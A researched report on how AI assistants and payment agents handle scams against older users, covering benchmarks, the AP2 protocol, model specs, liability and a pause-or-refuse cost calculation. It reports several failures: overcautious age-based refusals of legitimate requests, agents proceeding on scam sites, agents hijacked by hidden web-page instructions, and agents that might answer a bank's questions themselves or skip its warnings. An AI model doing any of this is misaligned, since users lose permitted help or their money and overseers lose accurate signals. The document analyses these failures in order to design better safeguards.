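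One reason may be that a request for instructions prompts the model to produce them rather than to look for danger, as it would if asked for a safety judgement.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The researchers measured it only on unsafe prompts, so a model that labeled every prompt unsafe would have scored 100%. Part of Gemini's 95% could come from labeling prompts unsafe too readily, much as the Kenyans who read tips about scams then rejected more genuine messages. A model can also answer a risky question safely without labeling it unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled 80% of the prompts unsafe but answered 90% safely.

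*ScamWorld* provides stronger evidence and tests six models from 2026. It also includes genuine websites, so a model can't score well by flagging every site. When researchers asked whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, and none wrongly flagged more than 9% of the genuine ones. When the same models had a task to complete on the scam sites, they stopped and warned the user in only 75% of runs. The most cautious model, GPT-5.6 Luna, went ahead with the harmful step in 11% of runs, and the least cautious, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in 35%. The models recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them when researchers asked about those sites directly.

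Designers could make the safety judgement a separate step before an assistant takes any risky action. Fan and colleagues built a safeguard that works this way. A filter first checks the user's message for risks to older people. If it finds one, the safeguard identifies the type of risk and adds hidden instructions telling the main model to explain the danger, avoid enabling it and offer a safer alternative.

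This raised the share of safe answers from 28% to 82% for Llama 4 Maverick, from 40% to 92% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 90% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while gpt-oss-120b reached only 48%. Checking the answer afterwards seems less promising, since Llama 4 Maverick objected to just 22% of its own answers that the researchers showed it.

The hidden instructions closely match the two tests used for scoring, so part of the improvement came from telling the models how the researchers would mark them. This is acceptable, because a good assistant should do these things anyway. A more serious problem is that *GrandGuard* reports the safeguard's effect only on unsafe prompts, whereas *ScamWorld* also measured how its one-sentence warning affected genuine tasks.

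### Age as a trigger for caution

GrandGuard treats a prompt as unsafe if the user is recognisably old, the request fits a risk type and the user mentions no precautions. The user doesn't have to show signs of confusion or pressure. Fan and colleagues defend this approach with the example of someone who wants to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark, a task that is more dangerous for a person with poor balance.

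Age is a weaker guide to financial risk than to physical risk, since older Americans report losing money to fraud less often than younger ones. A fall from a ladder will usually injure an 80-year-old more than a 30-year-old, but a convincing scam call telling them to move their money to a "safe account" can empty either person's bank account.

The researchers also wrote a policy for the filter, with stricter rules for messages that involve someone aged 65 or over or contain other signs of old age, such as references to retirement. One of its examples of an unsafe request is from a person who wants to rewrite a will quickly to leave out a son and favour a granddaughter who truly cares for them. The granddaughter may be applying pressure, so suggesting a lawyer who will see the person alone would be sensible. But people are generally free to favour one relative over another. Because the safeguard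 has the main model explain why it can't comply, the model might refuse a competent 70-year-old when it would tell a 45-year-old how to change a will.

Relying on age also gives younger victims less protection. Suppose a recently widowed man of 50 asks how to add a payee because an adviser he met online wants him to buy a special bond. The stricter rules don't apply to him, so he gets only the standard filter, which caught 38% of GrandGuard's unsafe prompts. FINRA's Rule 2165 has a similar gap.

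The policy is stricter still when a message mentions dementia or confusion. Any request that involves making a financial decision then counts as unsafe, unless the person only wants information. A woman with early dementia who wants to pay a $60 electricity bill could fall under this rule. Under English law, the test would be whether she understands that particular payment, and she may well understand it.

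The policy is also inconsistent about people who ask for help. It permits a model to analyse a situation and help the user decide whether it is a scam, but a separate note classes any message that describes a possible scam without an explicit warning as unsafe, whatever else the user wants. An older man who describes a strange phone call and asks whether it is genuine could fall under either rule. Assistants should encourage this kind of question, so he needs a direct answer.

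Fan and colleagues recognise the danger of stereotyping and advise developers to treat age as one clue among several, avoid patronising language and guard against excessive refusals. Their benchmark gives developers little help with this, because it rewards models for caution towards older users without measuring whether that caution is needless.

### False alarms on the safe versions

The researchers tested their filters on both unsafe prompts and safe versions of them. Retraining Llama Guard 3 on GrandGuard examples raised the share of unsafe prompts it caught from 36% to 96%. Giving gpt-oss-safeguard-20b the written policy raised its share from 38% to 86%. The published precision and recall figures imply that each improved filter wrongly flagged about 4% of the safe prompts.

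When the researchers left safe examples out of the training data, the retrained Llama Guard still caught about 96% of unsafe prompts but also flagged roughly 87% of safe ones. A company that measured only the share of unsafe prompts caught would have seen no difference between this version and the one trained with safe examples.

Even with a 4% error rate, most flags would be false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose older users send an assistant 1,000 messages about money, ten of them risky. The better filter would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 40 harmless ones, so four out of five flags would be wrong. That might be acceptable if the assistant responded to a flag by asking one quick question, but not if it refused the request.

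The 4% may also understate how often the filter would stop a capable 72-year-old from doing something unusual but legitimate. A model made the safe versions by removing whatever seemed unsafe, which could be the risky request or the mention of age. The ten chat models were not tested on the safe versions, so Claude's high score could reflect good judgement, a general tendency to be cautious, or both.

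A fairer test would repeat the same request with the user's age given as 35, 55 and 75, and separately vary whether a stranger was pressing the user to pay. If a model's answers became more cautious as the age rose but didn't change when a stranger was involved, the model would be relying on the wrong clue.

Sixty online participants judged samples of 100 prompts and 100 answers, and their majority verdict usually matched GrandGuard's labels. Only eight participants were 65 or over, according to Fan and colleagues. The researchers also told participants that a request could be unsafe for an older person even if it was safe for a younger one. The agreement therefore suggests that the rule is clear, but it doesn't suggest that older users would accept it.

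Training older people to spot scams themselves would avoid some of these problems, but its effect may fade. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 144 older adults in China different kinds of training. Those who practised against a simulated scammer or advised a simulated victim became better at spotting signs of fraud than those who only read about it, but at a follow-up the groups no longer differed.

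### Updating the risk as a conversation unfolds

Each GrandGuard prompt is a single message, but many scams become recognisable only gradually. In *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams*, Ghafariasl, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models to score a conversation's risk from 0 to 10 and update the score after each exchange.

In the safe-account call, for example, the caller's introduction might score 3, his claim that someone is using the account 5, and his request to move the savings 9. An assistant with such a score could stay silent at first and question the user only when the evidence was stronger, so it would not interrupt every genuine call from a bank.

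The researchers used ChatGPT to write 600 training conversations and 40 test conversations about investments, charities or technical support, each between an older person and a caller or correspondent. They paired each scam with a legitimate conversation similar in topic and style, so that the models couldn't rely on suspicious words alone. Another language model assigned the "correct" risk scores, and the researchers checked a sample.

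The best model, a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, was off by 1.56 points on average. It came within one point of the assigned score in 24 of 40 cases but was off by at least five points in five others. With an error that large, the model could rate a harmless conversation as high-risk or miss a scam.

Phi-4-mini was off by an average of 2.06 points and tended to score harmless conversations too high, sometimes at 8 or 9. It failed to produce a usable score in five of the 40 cases. A third model was off by an average of 5.58 points, which is worse than giving every conversation a 5, since that score can never be off by more than five points. The fourth produced too few usable scores to evaluate.

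These results show that a very small model can learn the task to some extent. This matters because a phone could run such a model without sending conversations elsewhere. But Ghafariasl and colleagues don't report a test on a phone, and their conversations were invented. Their error figures measure how closely the model agrees with another language model, not whether actual fraud occurred. The test also seems to include only one score per conversation, so it can't show whether the warning would come before the victim paid.

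### Google's scam interviewer

An assistant can use a score to decide when to ask questions, but it still has to ask good ones. Bank tellers do this by following up on vague answers. *CASE* (Jaipuria, Gatto and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversational agent Google built that does something similar for people who report fraud in Google Pay in India.

The interview begins when a user starts a fraud report. Every user gets the same first question, and a Gemini model then asks about the first contact, how the scammer gained the user's trust and what led to the payment. The model must not promise a refund or give financial advice, and it must end the conversation if the user wants to stop. Another model checks the user's messages for harmful content. After the interview, a third model turns the transcript into a short record of whether the user was scammed, how the scam worked and where it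 began. Investigators read these records, and Google also uses them to improve its fraud detection.

More than 45% of the people who started an interview answered at least three follow-up questions. That is a good response for a voluntary conversation, but more than half stopped sooner, even though they had chosen to report a problem. Someone in a hurry to pay may have even less patience, so an assistant should ask its most useful question first.

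The researchers compared the final records with human reviewers' judgements on nearly 3,000 real conversations. In 83.8% of cases, the system agreed with the reviewers on whether the user had been scammed, and in 75.1% it agreed on the type of scam. The first figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the reviewers found a scam. If they found one in 80% of cases, a system that always answered "scam" would agree with them 80% of the time.

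Google expects the interviews to increase the share of scams it detects by about 21%. In their summary, Jaipuria and colleagues describe this as an observed increase in action against scams, but in their results section they call it a projection, made after only a partial launch. They tested the system only in English and give no separate results for older users. They don't compare the interview with a well-designed form, so it is unclear how much the conversation contributed.

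The greatest difference between CASE and a payment assistant is timing. People who report fraud already suspect a scam and want to explain what happened. The man with the safe-account call wants his money moved, and the scammer may be telling him what to say. CASE shows that software can get many willing people to describe a scam, which is much easier than getting the truth from someone with a cover story.

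### From giving advice to making payments

An agent that can make payments could pass GrandGuard's first test and still lose the user's money. It might explain that the call is probably a scam, then make the transfer because the user asked for it. The most important result for such an agent is whether the money left the account.

A payment request may also contain no sign of risk. GrandGuard's prompts all contain a recognisable risk, because the researchers discarded those that didn't. A request such as "Send $40,000 to this account" reveals almost nothing by itself. To recognise the risk, the agent would need to connect the request with the phone call, the new payee or the user's past payments, and GrandGuard gives the models none of that information. The small models that score conversations receive the dialogue but don't decide whether a payment should go ahead. CASE begins only after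 the user has become suspicious.

GrandGuard also tests only one answer, but a scam victim may argue with the agent. The man could reply that his bank has already confirmed the transfer and that every minute of delay puts his savings at greater risk. An agent that gave the right warning the first time might comply on the third request, or it might keep refusing a genuine payment after the user had cleared up the misunderstanding.

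To test this, researchers could give an agent a simulated phone and bank account and have a scammer coach the user's replies. They would need to include genuine payments that are just as unusual, then count both the money lost to fraud and the honest payments that failed. *ScamWorld* comes closest to this test because its agents can make simulated payments, but its scams are on websites the agent visits, and no scammer coaches the user by phone to insist.

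## What payment agents check before they spend a user's money

Companies that let AI agents make payments have mostly tried to stop the agents from spending money their users never agreed to spend. Their checks do this fairly well, but they do little for a user who agreed because someone lied to him.

### Three ways to let an agent pay

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. More than 60 firms backed it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The user signs a digital mandate setting out what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. Shops and payment companies can then check the mandate instead of trusting the agent.

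Card networks have their own schemes for agent payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents pay by card, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

The same article describes a simpler arrangement at Robinhood, an American broker. Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account, lets the customer set hard spending limits, and provides a kill switch that shuts the agent off with one tap. A faulty agent can lose only what is in that account. This also gives a scam victim some protection, since an agent with $500 can't send $40,000. But a scammer who has persuaded someone to move his savings can probably persuade him to top up the account first. The victim also has no reason to use the kill switch, because the agent is doing what he asked.

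### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Suppose a woman asks her agent to find a pair of limited-edition gold trainers and buy them for no more than $200 without checking with her first. This example is based on sample records in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

1. The agent tells her what it thinks she wants and drafts two mandates. One covers the order (the shoes and the shop), and the other covers the payment (the card, the shop and the $200 maximum).
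2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, not a language model, shows her both mandates. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the software signs them. Only this agent can use them, and they expire after an hour.
3. The agent finds the shoes for $199. The shop sends it a signed record of the order, and the agent signs final versions of both mandates for that order.
4. Her digital wallet checks the price, shop and card against what she approved, then releases a payment code for this purchase.
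5. The agent gives the code and the order mandate to the shop, which checks that the order is one she allowed.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the code belongs to this order and sends the payment to the bank that issued her card. The bank can approve it, decline it or ask her to confirm it herself, for example in her banking app.
7. If the bank approves, the shop and the processor issue signed receipts. The money then moves between the banks over the next few days, as with any card purchase.

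If she is present when the agent finds the shoes, she approves the final order herself and doesn't need to set limits in advance.

These steps protect her well against a faulty or hijacked agent. If it tries to spend $250, or hidden text on a web page leads it to try another shop, the purchase fails the checks. AP2's designers assume nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from working, so they treat every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

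AP2 is currently better suited to shopping than to the bank transfers that many scammers want. According to its documentation, the first version supports cards, and real-time bank transfers are a future addition. However, its technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, already allows payments that push money directly to the seller.

### A valid signature from a deceived user

Suppose the man with the safe-account call could use the same process for a transfer. His agent drafts a mandate for $40,000 to the account number the caller gave him. He reads it and approves it with his fingerprint. Every check succeeds because the amount and payee match what he approved.

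Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told an American Banker conference that banks need to confirm four things about a payment by an agent: they have the right human, the right agent is acting for that human, the agent has permission, and the customer intended what the agent did. The man's transfer meets all four conditions.

AP2's list of threats includes stolen mandates, altered payments and hijacked agents, but not deceived users. That is a reasonable limit for a payment protocol, since a signature can't show why someone signed. The specification calls for "informed" consent, but the man knows only the amount and the account number, and is wrong about who owns the account. Similarly, the shop's signature shows that nobody has altered the offer, but a fake shop can sign its offers too.

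Some of AP2's limits could still help him if he set them before anyone was pressuring him. A list of permitted payees would exclude the "safe account". A mandate can also set the earliest date for a payment, so an assistant could delay large payments to new accounts until the next day. Developers can add other kinds of limit, and a company that receives one it doesn't recognise must treat the payment as failing the check.

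But none of these limits will stop him if he can sign a new mandate during the call. An assistant could wait a day before applying any looser limit. This would be a nuisance in a real emergency, though he could still pay through his bank.

### What developers tell their models to do

The agent's language model also comes with its developer's rules about when to follow instructions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which the company has since updated, requires the agent and the user to agree on the task's scope, which covers what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must pause. In one example, before booking a trip to London, an assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline and asks the user to confirm them.

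The agent must stay within that scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. It may "politely push back" against a harmful request but should respect the user's final decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants its models to follow legitimate instructions, even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy.

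Anthropic starts from a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), its rules for its Claude models. Claude can express concern about a risky personal choice but should respect the person's right to make it. It should also avoid actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm", even if the user asks for them. When weighing a possible harm, Claude should consider how vulnerable the people involved are and whether they consented.

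These rules conflict for the man who got the safe-account call. The money is his, but losing it would do severe and probably irreversible harm. The constitution also tells Claude to consider a user's final goals as well as the immediate request, which may help resolve the conflict. His final goal is to keep his savings safe, and the transfer would defeat it. This reasoning wouldn't justify blocking payments from the retired teacher who knows her online companion is probably lying and is happy to pay him anyway.

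In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights and feels close to "universal truths" asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The recommended answer suggests rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one, and doesn't include any flights. OpenAI therefore accepts that an assistant may withhold help with a legal purchase when the user seems unwell. It is less clear how far this extends to a healthy man who is frightened because a caller has lied to him.

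Both companies also want their models to avoid unnecessary questions. OpenAI warns that frequent confirmations could teach people to approve everything automatically. But it wants the assistant to check before a costly action if the request seems to conflict with what the user wants, or if it is unclear where the instructions came from. An account number dictated by a stranger is a good reason to check.

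Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. If 1,000 people ask to send $40,000 to a new account, many are probably buying a car or paying a builder. If all 1,000 are also on the phone with someone who says their savings are in danger, far more of them are being scammed. The best response therefore depends on how much the agent can see.

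The rules also limit what an agent may do besides declining. In another OpenAI example, a user is worried about someone loitering outside the house, and OpenAI considers it overstepping for the assistant to announce that it is contacting the police. By the same logic, an agent shouldn't phone the man's daughter about the transfer unless he has agreed to such calls in advance. Anthropic wants Claude to say openly when it won't help with something, so the user can look elsewhere.

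### Rules and observed behaviour

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies acknowledge that the models don't always comply. In OpenAI's tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance with the Model Spec, but those tests covered only text conversations, not agents that take actions. The agents in *ScamWorld* often went ahead on sites they could identify as scams when asked, so a model's written rules are weak evidence of how it will handle a payment.

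When OpenAI launched Operator, an early agent that could use websites, it said the agent should ask for approval before "submitting an order or sending an email", Futurism reported. OpenAI still requires explicit approval for riskier actions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Warns Malicious Links Could Undermine Agentic AI*.

Asking for approval is a good way to catch the agent's mistakes, such as the wrong size or an extra zero. It is much less useful when the user is mistaken. A man caught in a safe-account scam will approve a message that says "Send $40,000?" because that is what he wants to do. The message has a better chance of stopping him if it also warns him about such scams.

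### What the bank no longer sees

Many banks' fraud systems analyze how a customer behaves in the banking app as well as the payment itself. Someone entering an account number dictated over the phone may type in short bursts, hesitate between screens or spend a long time on a warning. If an agent makes the payment, the bank loses those clues, because the agent enters the number the same way whether its user is calm or terrified.

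Banks may not know that an agent is involved. Faulkner, in *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, writes that the banks he works with can't reliably distinguish a customer from the customer's agent. Older bots were easier to spot because they moved through a site differently and didn't run on the customer's device. Faulkner runs Darwinium, which sells fraud controls, so he has an interest in describing the problem as serious. But Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the American bank Truist, made a similar point at the American Banker conference. He had recently built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his bank's systems would notice they weren't him.

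In Darwinium's survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders, 55% had already seen legitimate agents acting on customers' accounts. Fraud systems trained on human behaviour could mistakenly block legitimate agents or treat an agent's smooth, quick session as a sign that nothing is wrong.

AP2 could restore some of the lost information. A payment can carry a signal that an agent was involved, and the bank can interrupt the purchase to question the customer directly. PayPal argues that without a common standard, fraud systems would receive inconsistent data from different agents. But the bank can't learn from the agent signal alone that the user was on the phone with a stranger.

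An agent cannot easily replace the user's own answers to a bank's questions. If the bank asks what a payment is for, an agent trying to finish its task might choose "paying a friend" and continue. It might also skip a scam warning, so the user never sees it. An agent should pass the bank's questions and warnings to the user word for word, and never answer the questions itself.

### Who bears the loss

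A purchase can go wrong in several ways, and the signed records are more useful for some than for others.

| What went wrong | What the records would show | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought something the user had ruled out | A payment outside the user's limits | Which company should refund it? |
| A website hijacked the agent but stayed within the limits | A payment within the user's limits | Did the user authorise it by setting those limits? |
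| A scammer deceived the user | A payment the user approved | Should anyone have stopped it? |
| The agent wrongly refused to pay | No payment, and perhaps a note of the refusal | Did the agent's maker have any duty to pay? |

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives an example of the first problem. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction not to buy. AP2 could supply much of that connection, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records.

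A complete record may even weaken a deceived user's claim for a refund, because it proves that he approved the payment. US federal law limits customers' losses from electronic transfers they didn't authorise, but it generally doesn't require banks to refund customers whom scammers tricked into sending money. British banks must refund many such victims, but they can refuse if the customer carelessly ignored a warning. It is hard to say that a customer ignored a warning if only the agent received it.

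The victim might instead blame the agent's maker. A human agent who knew that a client was about to pay a fraudster would normally have to tell the client. Software isn't a legal person, so the victim would have to show that the company behind it owed a similar duty. That argument is largely untested. The company's terms may also put the risk on the customer. Under Robinhood's terms, the user assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", though a court might not enforce such a term in every case.

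This uncertainty could discourage companies from looking for scams. If an assistant monitors calls, detects a likely scam and then pays anyway, the victim's lawyer could use its logs as evidence against the company, whereas a company that never checked for scams can say it didn't know about this one. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting companies that pause or decline payments in good faith, as FINRA's safe harbour does for brokers, while still letting customers challenge careless refusals.

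A wrongful refusal can also harm the user, for example if a buyer misses the deadline for a house deposit. A bank normally has to carry out a customer's clear instruction, but an assistant's maker may have no such duty unless its contract creates one. The loss is smaller if the user can pay another way and the agent tells them at once that it hasn't paid. An agent that silently drops a payment could do much more harm, because the user may not find out until the deadline has passed.

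People who work on fraud don't agree on who should be liable. When Darwinium asked who is responsible if an agent's transaction goes wrong, 39% chose the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank, according to Faulkner. Many respondents probably work for banks or merchants, which may partly explain why the AI provider came first. The question also covered every kind of failure, so the answers don't show who respondents think is responsible when a user has been deceived.

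More than one party may share the blame. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a hypothetical agent whose user asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, a mistake that several parties could have prevented. Similarly, an assistant could have asked the man about his caller, and his bank could have held the transfer.

Proposed US rules wouldn't settle this. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had given an agent authority. Luitel notes that NIST's first effort on agent identity covers agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents for later. Better proof of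 authority would help the shirt buyer far more than the man with the safe-account call, because he did give his agent authority.

### Should the bank or the agent act first?

The bank has a strong claim to the final decision. It knows the customer's past payments, can hold the money, and may know something about the receiving account. Customers can also complain about a bank to a regulator or an ombudsman. Until regulators set rules, Athinathan wants banks to route all agents through a "choke point" the banks control. Ward points out that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money. He expects consumer agents to need similar permissions and limits set by the bank.

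Security is another argument for relying on the bank. AP2 requires ordinary code to make its checks because language models are too easy to manipulate. A scammer who can coach a user through a bank's questions can also coach him through an agent's.

The argument for having the agent act first is that the bank may not realise it has a decision to make about the payment. The bank receives a valid instruction from the customer's own device but can't see the evidence about the caller, which stays on the phone. An instant transfer may also go through before anyone at the bank looks at it.

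These arguments are mostly compatible because they support different responses. The agent is better placed to ask a question or suggest a short pause, and the bank to impose a hold. If the user's answers are worrying, the agent can decline and offer to connect him to the bank.

The bank would make a better decision if it knew why the agent was worried, but AP2 is designed to keep the user's conversations with the agent private from payment companies. A short signal, such as "user on a call with an unsaved number", would reveal much less than a transcript, and the user could choose in advance whether to allow it. Without such a signal, the bank's approval is weak evidence that the call is not a scam. If the bank knows about the call, has spoken to the man without the caller listening and is satisfied that the payment is genuine, the agent has little reason to keep refusing.

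## Calculating when to pause, question or refuse

Whether an assistant should step in depends on how likely exploitation is, how much the user could lose, how often stepping in works, and how much it burdens someone whose payment is legitimate. A short calculation can combine all four. Several of its inputs are guesses, but the calculation also helps show which guesses affect the decision.

### The rule for stepping in

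Let p be the probability that an instruction involves exploitation, L the loss if the payment goes through, e the chance that the step prevents that loss, and C the cost of the step to a legitimate user. On average, the step saves p × e × L and costs (1 − p) × C. It does more good than harm when

p × e × L > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms that contain p gives a threshold:

p > C / (C + eL)

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), which is the same formula with eL as the benefit and C as the harm. They say the rule isn't widely used in clinics, because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the ones doctors apply.

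Payment thresholds can also look odd. Suppose £2,000 is at stake, and a pause prevents 30% of losses but costs a legitimate user £1 in time and annoyance. Pausing a victim's payment then saves £600 on average, as much as 600 needless pauses cost, so pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the user is a victim is above about 0.2%. If a refusal prevents 60% of losses but costs a legitimate user £300, it saves £1,200 per victim, as much as four needless refusals cost, so the threshold for refusing is 20%.

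### Forty real cases and a thousand false alarms

Suppose 50 out of 100,000 payment instructions are exploitative, and the assistant flags 80% of those and 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 40 exploitative instructions and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so just under 4% of its flags would be correct (its precision). Precision is this low despite the 1% false alarm rate because legitimate instructions outnumber exploitative ones by about 2,000 to one.

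Pausing every flagged payment would prevent £24,000 of losses at a cost of about £1,000. Refusing them all would prevent £48,000 but cost legitimate users about £300,000. Pausing all 100,000 instructions, without a detector, would prevent £30,000 but cost nearly £100,000.

### Why a refusal has to beat a pause

A probability of 25% is above the 20% threshold for refusal. Refusing the payment saves £300 on average and costs £225, so it beats doing nothing by £75. But pausing the same payment saves £150 and costs 75p, so it beats doing nothing by about £149. An assistant that compared refusal only with doing nothing would refuse the payment, even though pausing it is better.

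Each step should be compared with the next milder one, which already captures part of the benefit. Moving from a pause to a refusal saves another £600 per victim and costs another £299 per legitimate user. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if there are no more than two legitimate users for each victim, meaning the probability that a user is a victim is above about 33%.

With 40 real cases, refusals would stop being worthwhile after about 80 false alarms. To stay within that limit, the assistant could flag at most one legitimate payment in 1,250, instead of one in 100.

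### What a question adds

The assistant pauses or refuses based on its current estimate of the probability of fraud, but asking a question can change that estimate. Suppose the assistant asks the users making the 1,040 flagged payments who gave them the account number and why. Say 70% of victims give a worrying answer, such as "the man from the bank's fraud team", and so do 3% of legitimate users, perhaps because they misunderstand the question.

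| Answer | Victims | Legitimate users | Probability of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Worrying | 28 | 30 | 48% |
| Reassuring | 12 | 970 | 1.2% |

This calculation applies Bayes' rule by counting. A worrying answer is about 23 times as common among victims as among legitimate users (70% versus 3%), so it multiplies the odds of exploitation by 23, from 1 in 25 to nearly even. The assistant should then refuse. After a reassuring answer, the probability of exploitation is still above the threshold for a pause but far too low for a refusal.

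A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) applied this principle to medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. A doctor should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below one threshold, treat without further testing when it is above a higher one, and test only in between. If the question costs a legitimate user another £1, the assistant in this example should ask when the probability is between about 2% and 62%. It should just pause below that range and refuse without asking above it.

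The flagged payments, at 4%, fall near the bottom of the range. Asking first and refusing only after a worrying answer would bring a net benefit of about £30,000, compared with £23,000 from pausing them all.

### When the scammer supplies the answers

These gains depend on victims answering truthfully. ANZ's *Would I lie to you?* (2026) describes customers of the Australian bank who arrive with rehearsed stories, some wearing headphones so the scammer can tell them what to say. In cryptocurrency scams, victims learn to tell the bank that nobody is helping them and that they did their own research. The bank says such coaching is increasing but gives no figures. Which? also found that coaching victims past their bank's warnings was one of the two main tactics scammers used to get them to pay.

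If coaching cuts the share of victims who give a worrying answer from 70% to 20%, only eight of the 40 victims give one, while the number of legitimate users who do stays at 30. The probability that a user who gives a worrying answer is a victim is then 21%, too low for a refusal. No answer would now change the assistant's decision, so the question is useful only if it makes the victim stop and think.

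Coaching also makes a reassuring answer almost useless as evidence. Such an answer would lower the probability only from 4% to 3.2%, and an assistant that proceeded whenever the explanation was fluent would carry out the instructions of 32 of the 40 victims. Asking three more questions may not help much, because someone coached for the first has probably been coached for the rest. Multiplying the odds again after each answer would therefore make the assistant far too confident.

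Evidence of the coaching itself is much stronger. ANZ tells customers that anyone instructing them on what to say to their bank is probably a scammer. A teller rarely sees that instruction, but a device agent might see it in a message. If the agent found such instructions in eight of the 40 exploitative cases and mistakenly in one of the 1,000 legitimate ones, the probability of exploitation when it found them would be 89%, high enough to refuse without asking questions first.

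### Replacing guesses with published figures

The example's base rate of 50 in 100,000 is probably too high for ordinary transfers. Frontier Economics counted nine scam payments per 100,000 Faster Payments in the first year of Britain's refund rules. At that rate, the same detector's precision would fall to about 0.7%, which would still justify a pause but not a question. The true rate is higher, since 49% of victims in a survey hadn't tried to get their money back, and some of them may never have told their bank.

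The scam rate varies much more with where the money is going than with who sends it. The PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) covers payments up to early October 2024. Among the 14 largest banking groups, customers sent between 30 and 131 scam payments per million, depending on the group. But nearly 11% of the payments that reached one small firm, Guavapay, were fraudulent. That alone would have justified questioning every payment to the firm, but not refusing them. The regulator has since restricted Guavapay's business, so an assistant would need up-to-date figures.

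The assumed 80% detection rate is also generous. One large British bank told Frontier it detected 53% of scam value in 2025. The best published false-alarm figure comes from a three-month trial by Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments. *Pay.UK's fraud detection pilot exceeds expectations* reports a false-positive rate of 5:1, apparently meaning five false alarms for each real case, compared with 25 in the example. On that reading, about 17% of alerts would be real cases. Companies that hoped to sell the service tested the detector on past payments, and even their results would justify questioning a payment but not refusing it automatically.

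A loss of £2,000 is close to the British average for all APP fraud, which was £2,320 per case in 2025 (UK Finance's total losses divided by its number of cases). The average was about £9,200 for scammers posing as the police or a bank, £14,900 for investment scams and only £670 for purchase scams. One case can include many payments. Romance scam victims paid 9.7 times on average, losing £6,200 per case but about £640 per payment. L is the loss per case if stopping the first payment ends the scam, but at most the loss per payment if the victim pays the next week instead.

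The cost to a legitimate user is harder to price. Financial Ombudsman Service's *Understanding compensation for distress or inconvenience* gives one scale for firms' mistakes:

- An apology or less than £100 for a short delay or small error.
- Between £100 and £300 when it takes reasonable effort to sort out.
- Up to about £750 for considerable distress or disruption.
- Up to about £1,500 for substantial distress or potentially serious humiliation.

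The assumed £300 for a refusal is therefore at the top of the band for mistakes that take reasonable effort to sort out, and £1 for a pause is well below anything that would earn compensation. The awards are a rough guide, since most people whose payments are wrongly stopped never complain.

C can vary a lot between cases. In one case handled by the Channel Islands' financial ombudsman, CIFO, a man missed a deadline to put £20,000 into a tax-free savings account while his bank checked the payment. An adjudicator recommended £250 for distress and £190.04 for the extra tax. In CIFO's *Ombudsman Decision* on a delayed transfer for a property purchase, the bank had offered a couple £1,200, but they wanted £2,000.

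Nobody has published a good figure for e, the chance that a step prevents the loss, when a real scammer is on the phone. This uncertainty hardly matters for pausing but matters a great deal for refusing. If pausing prevented the loss in only 3% of cases instead of 30%, its threshold would rise to 1.6%, still below the example's precision of 4%. If refusing prevented the loss in only 10 percentage points more cases than pausing, its threshold would rise from 33% to 60%.

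### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| What changes | New assumption | Refusal beats a pause above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £2,000 at stake; refusal costs £300 and prevents 60% of losses | 33% |
| Much larger loss | £14,900, the average investment scam | 6% |
| Most of the money comes back | 80% refunded, leaving £400 | 71% |
| Urgent bill | Refusal costs £750 | 56% |
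| Easy to pay another way | Refusal costs £20 and prevents 35% of losses | 16% |
| Easy to pay another way, and the scammer insists | Refusal costs £20 and prevents 31% of losses | 49% |

Payments that can't be reversed justify stepping in sooner. In Britain, victims of scammers posing as the police or a bank got back 80% of their losses in 2025, according to UK Finance. But banks paid for most refunds, and Frontier found that receiving banks recovered and returned only 16% of the value claimed. If the aim is to reduce harm to everyone, the loss L should be the full sum even when the user will get a refund.

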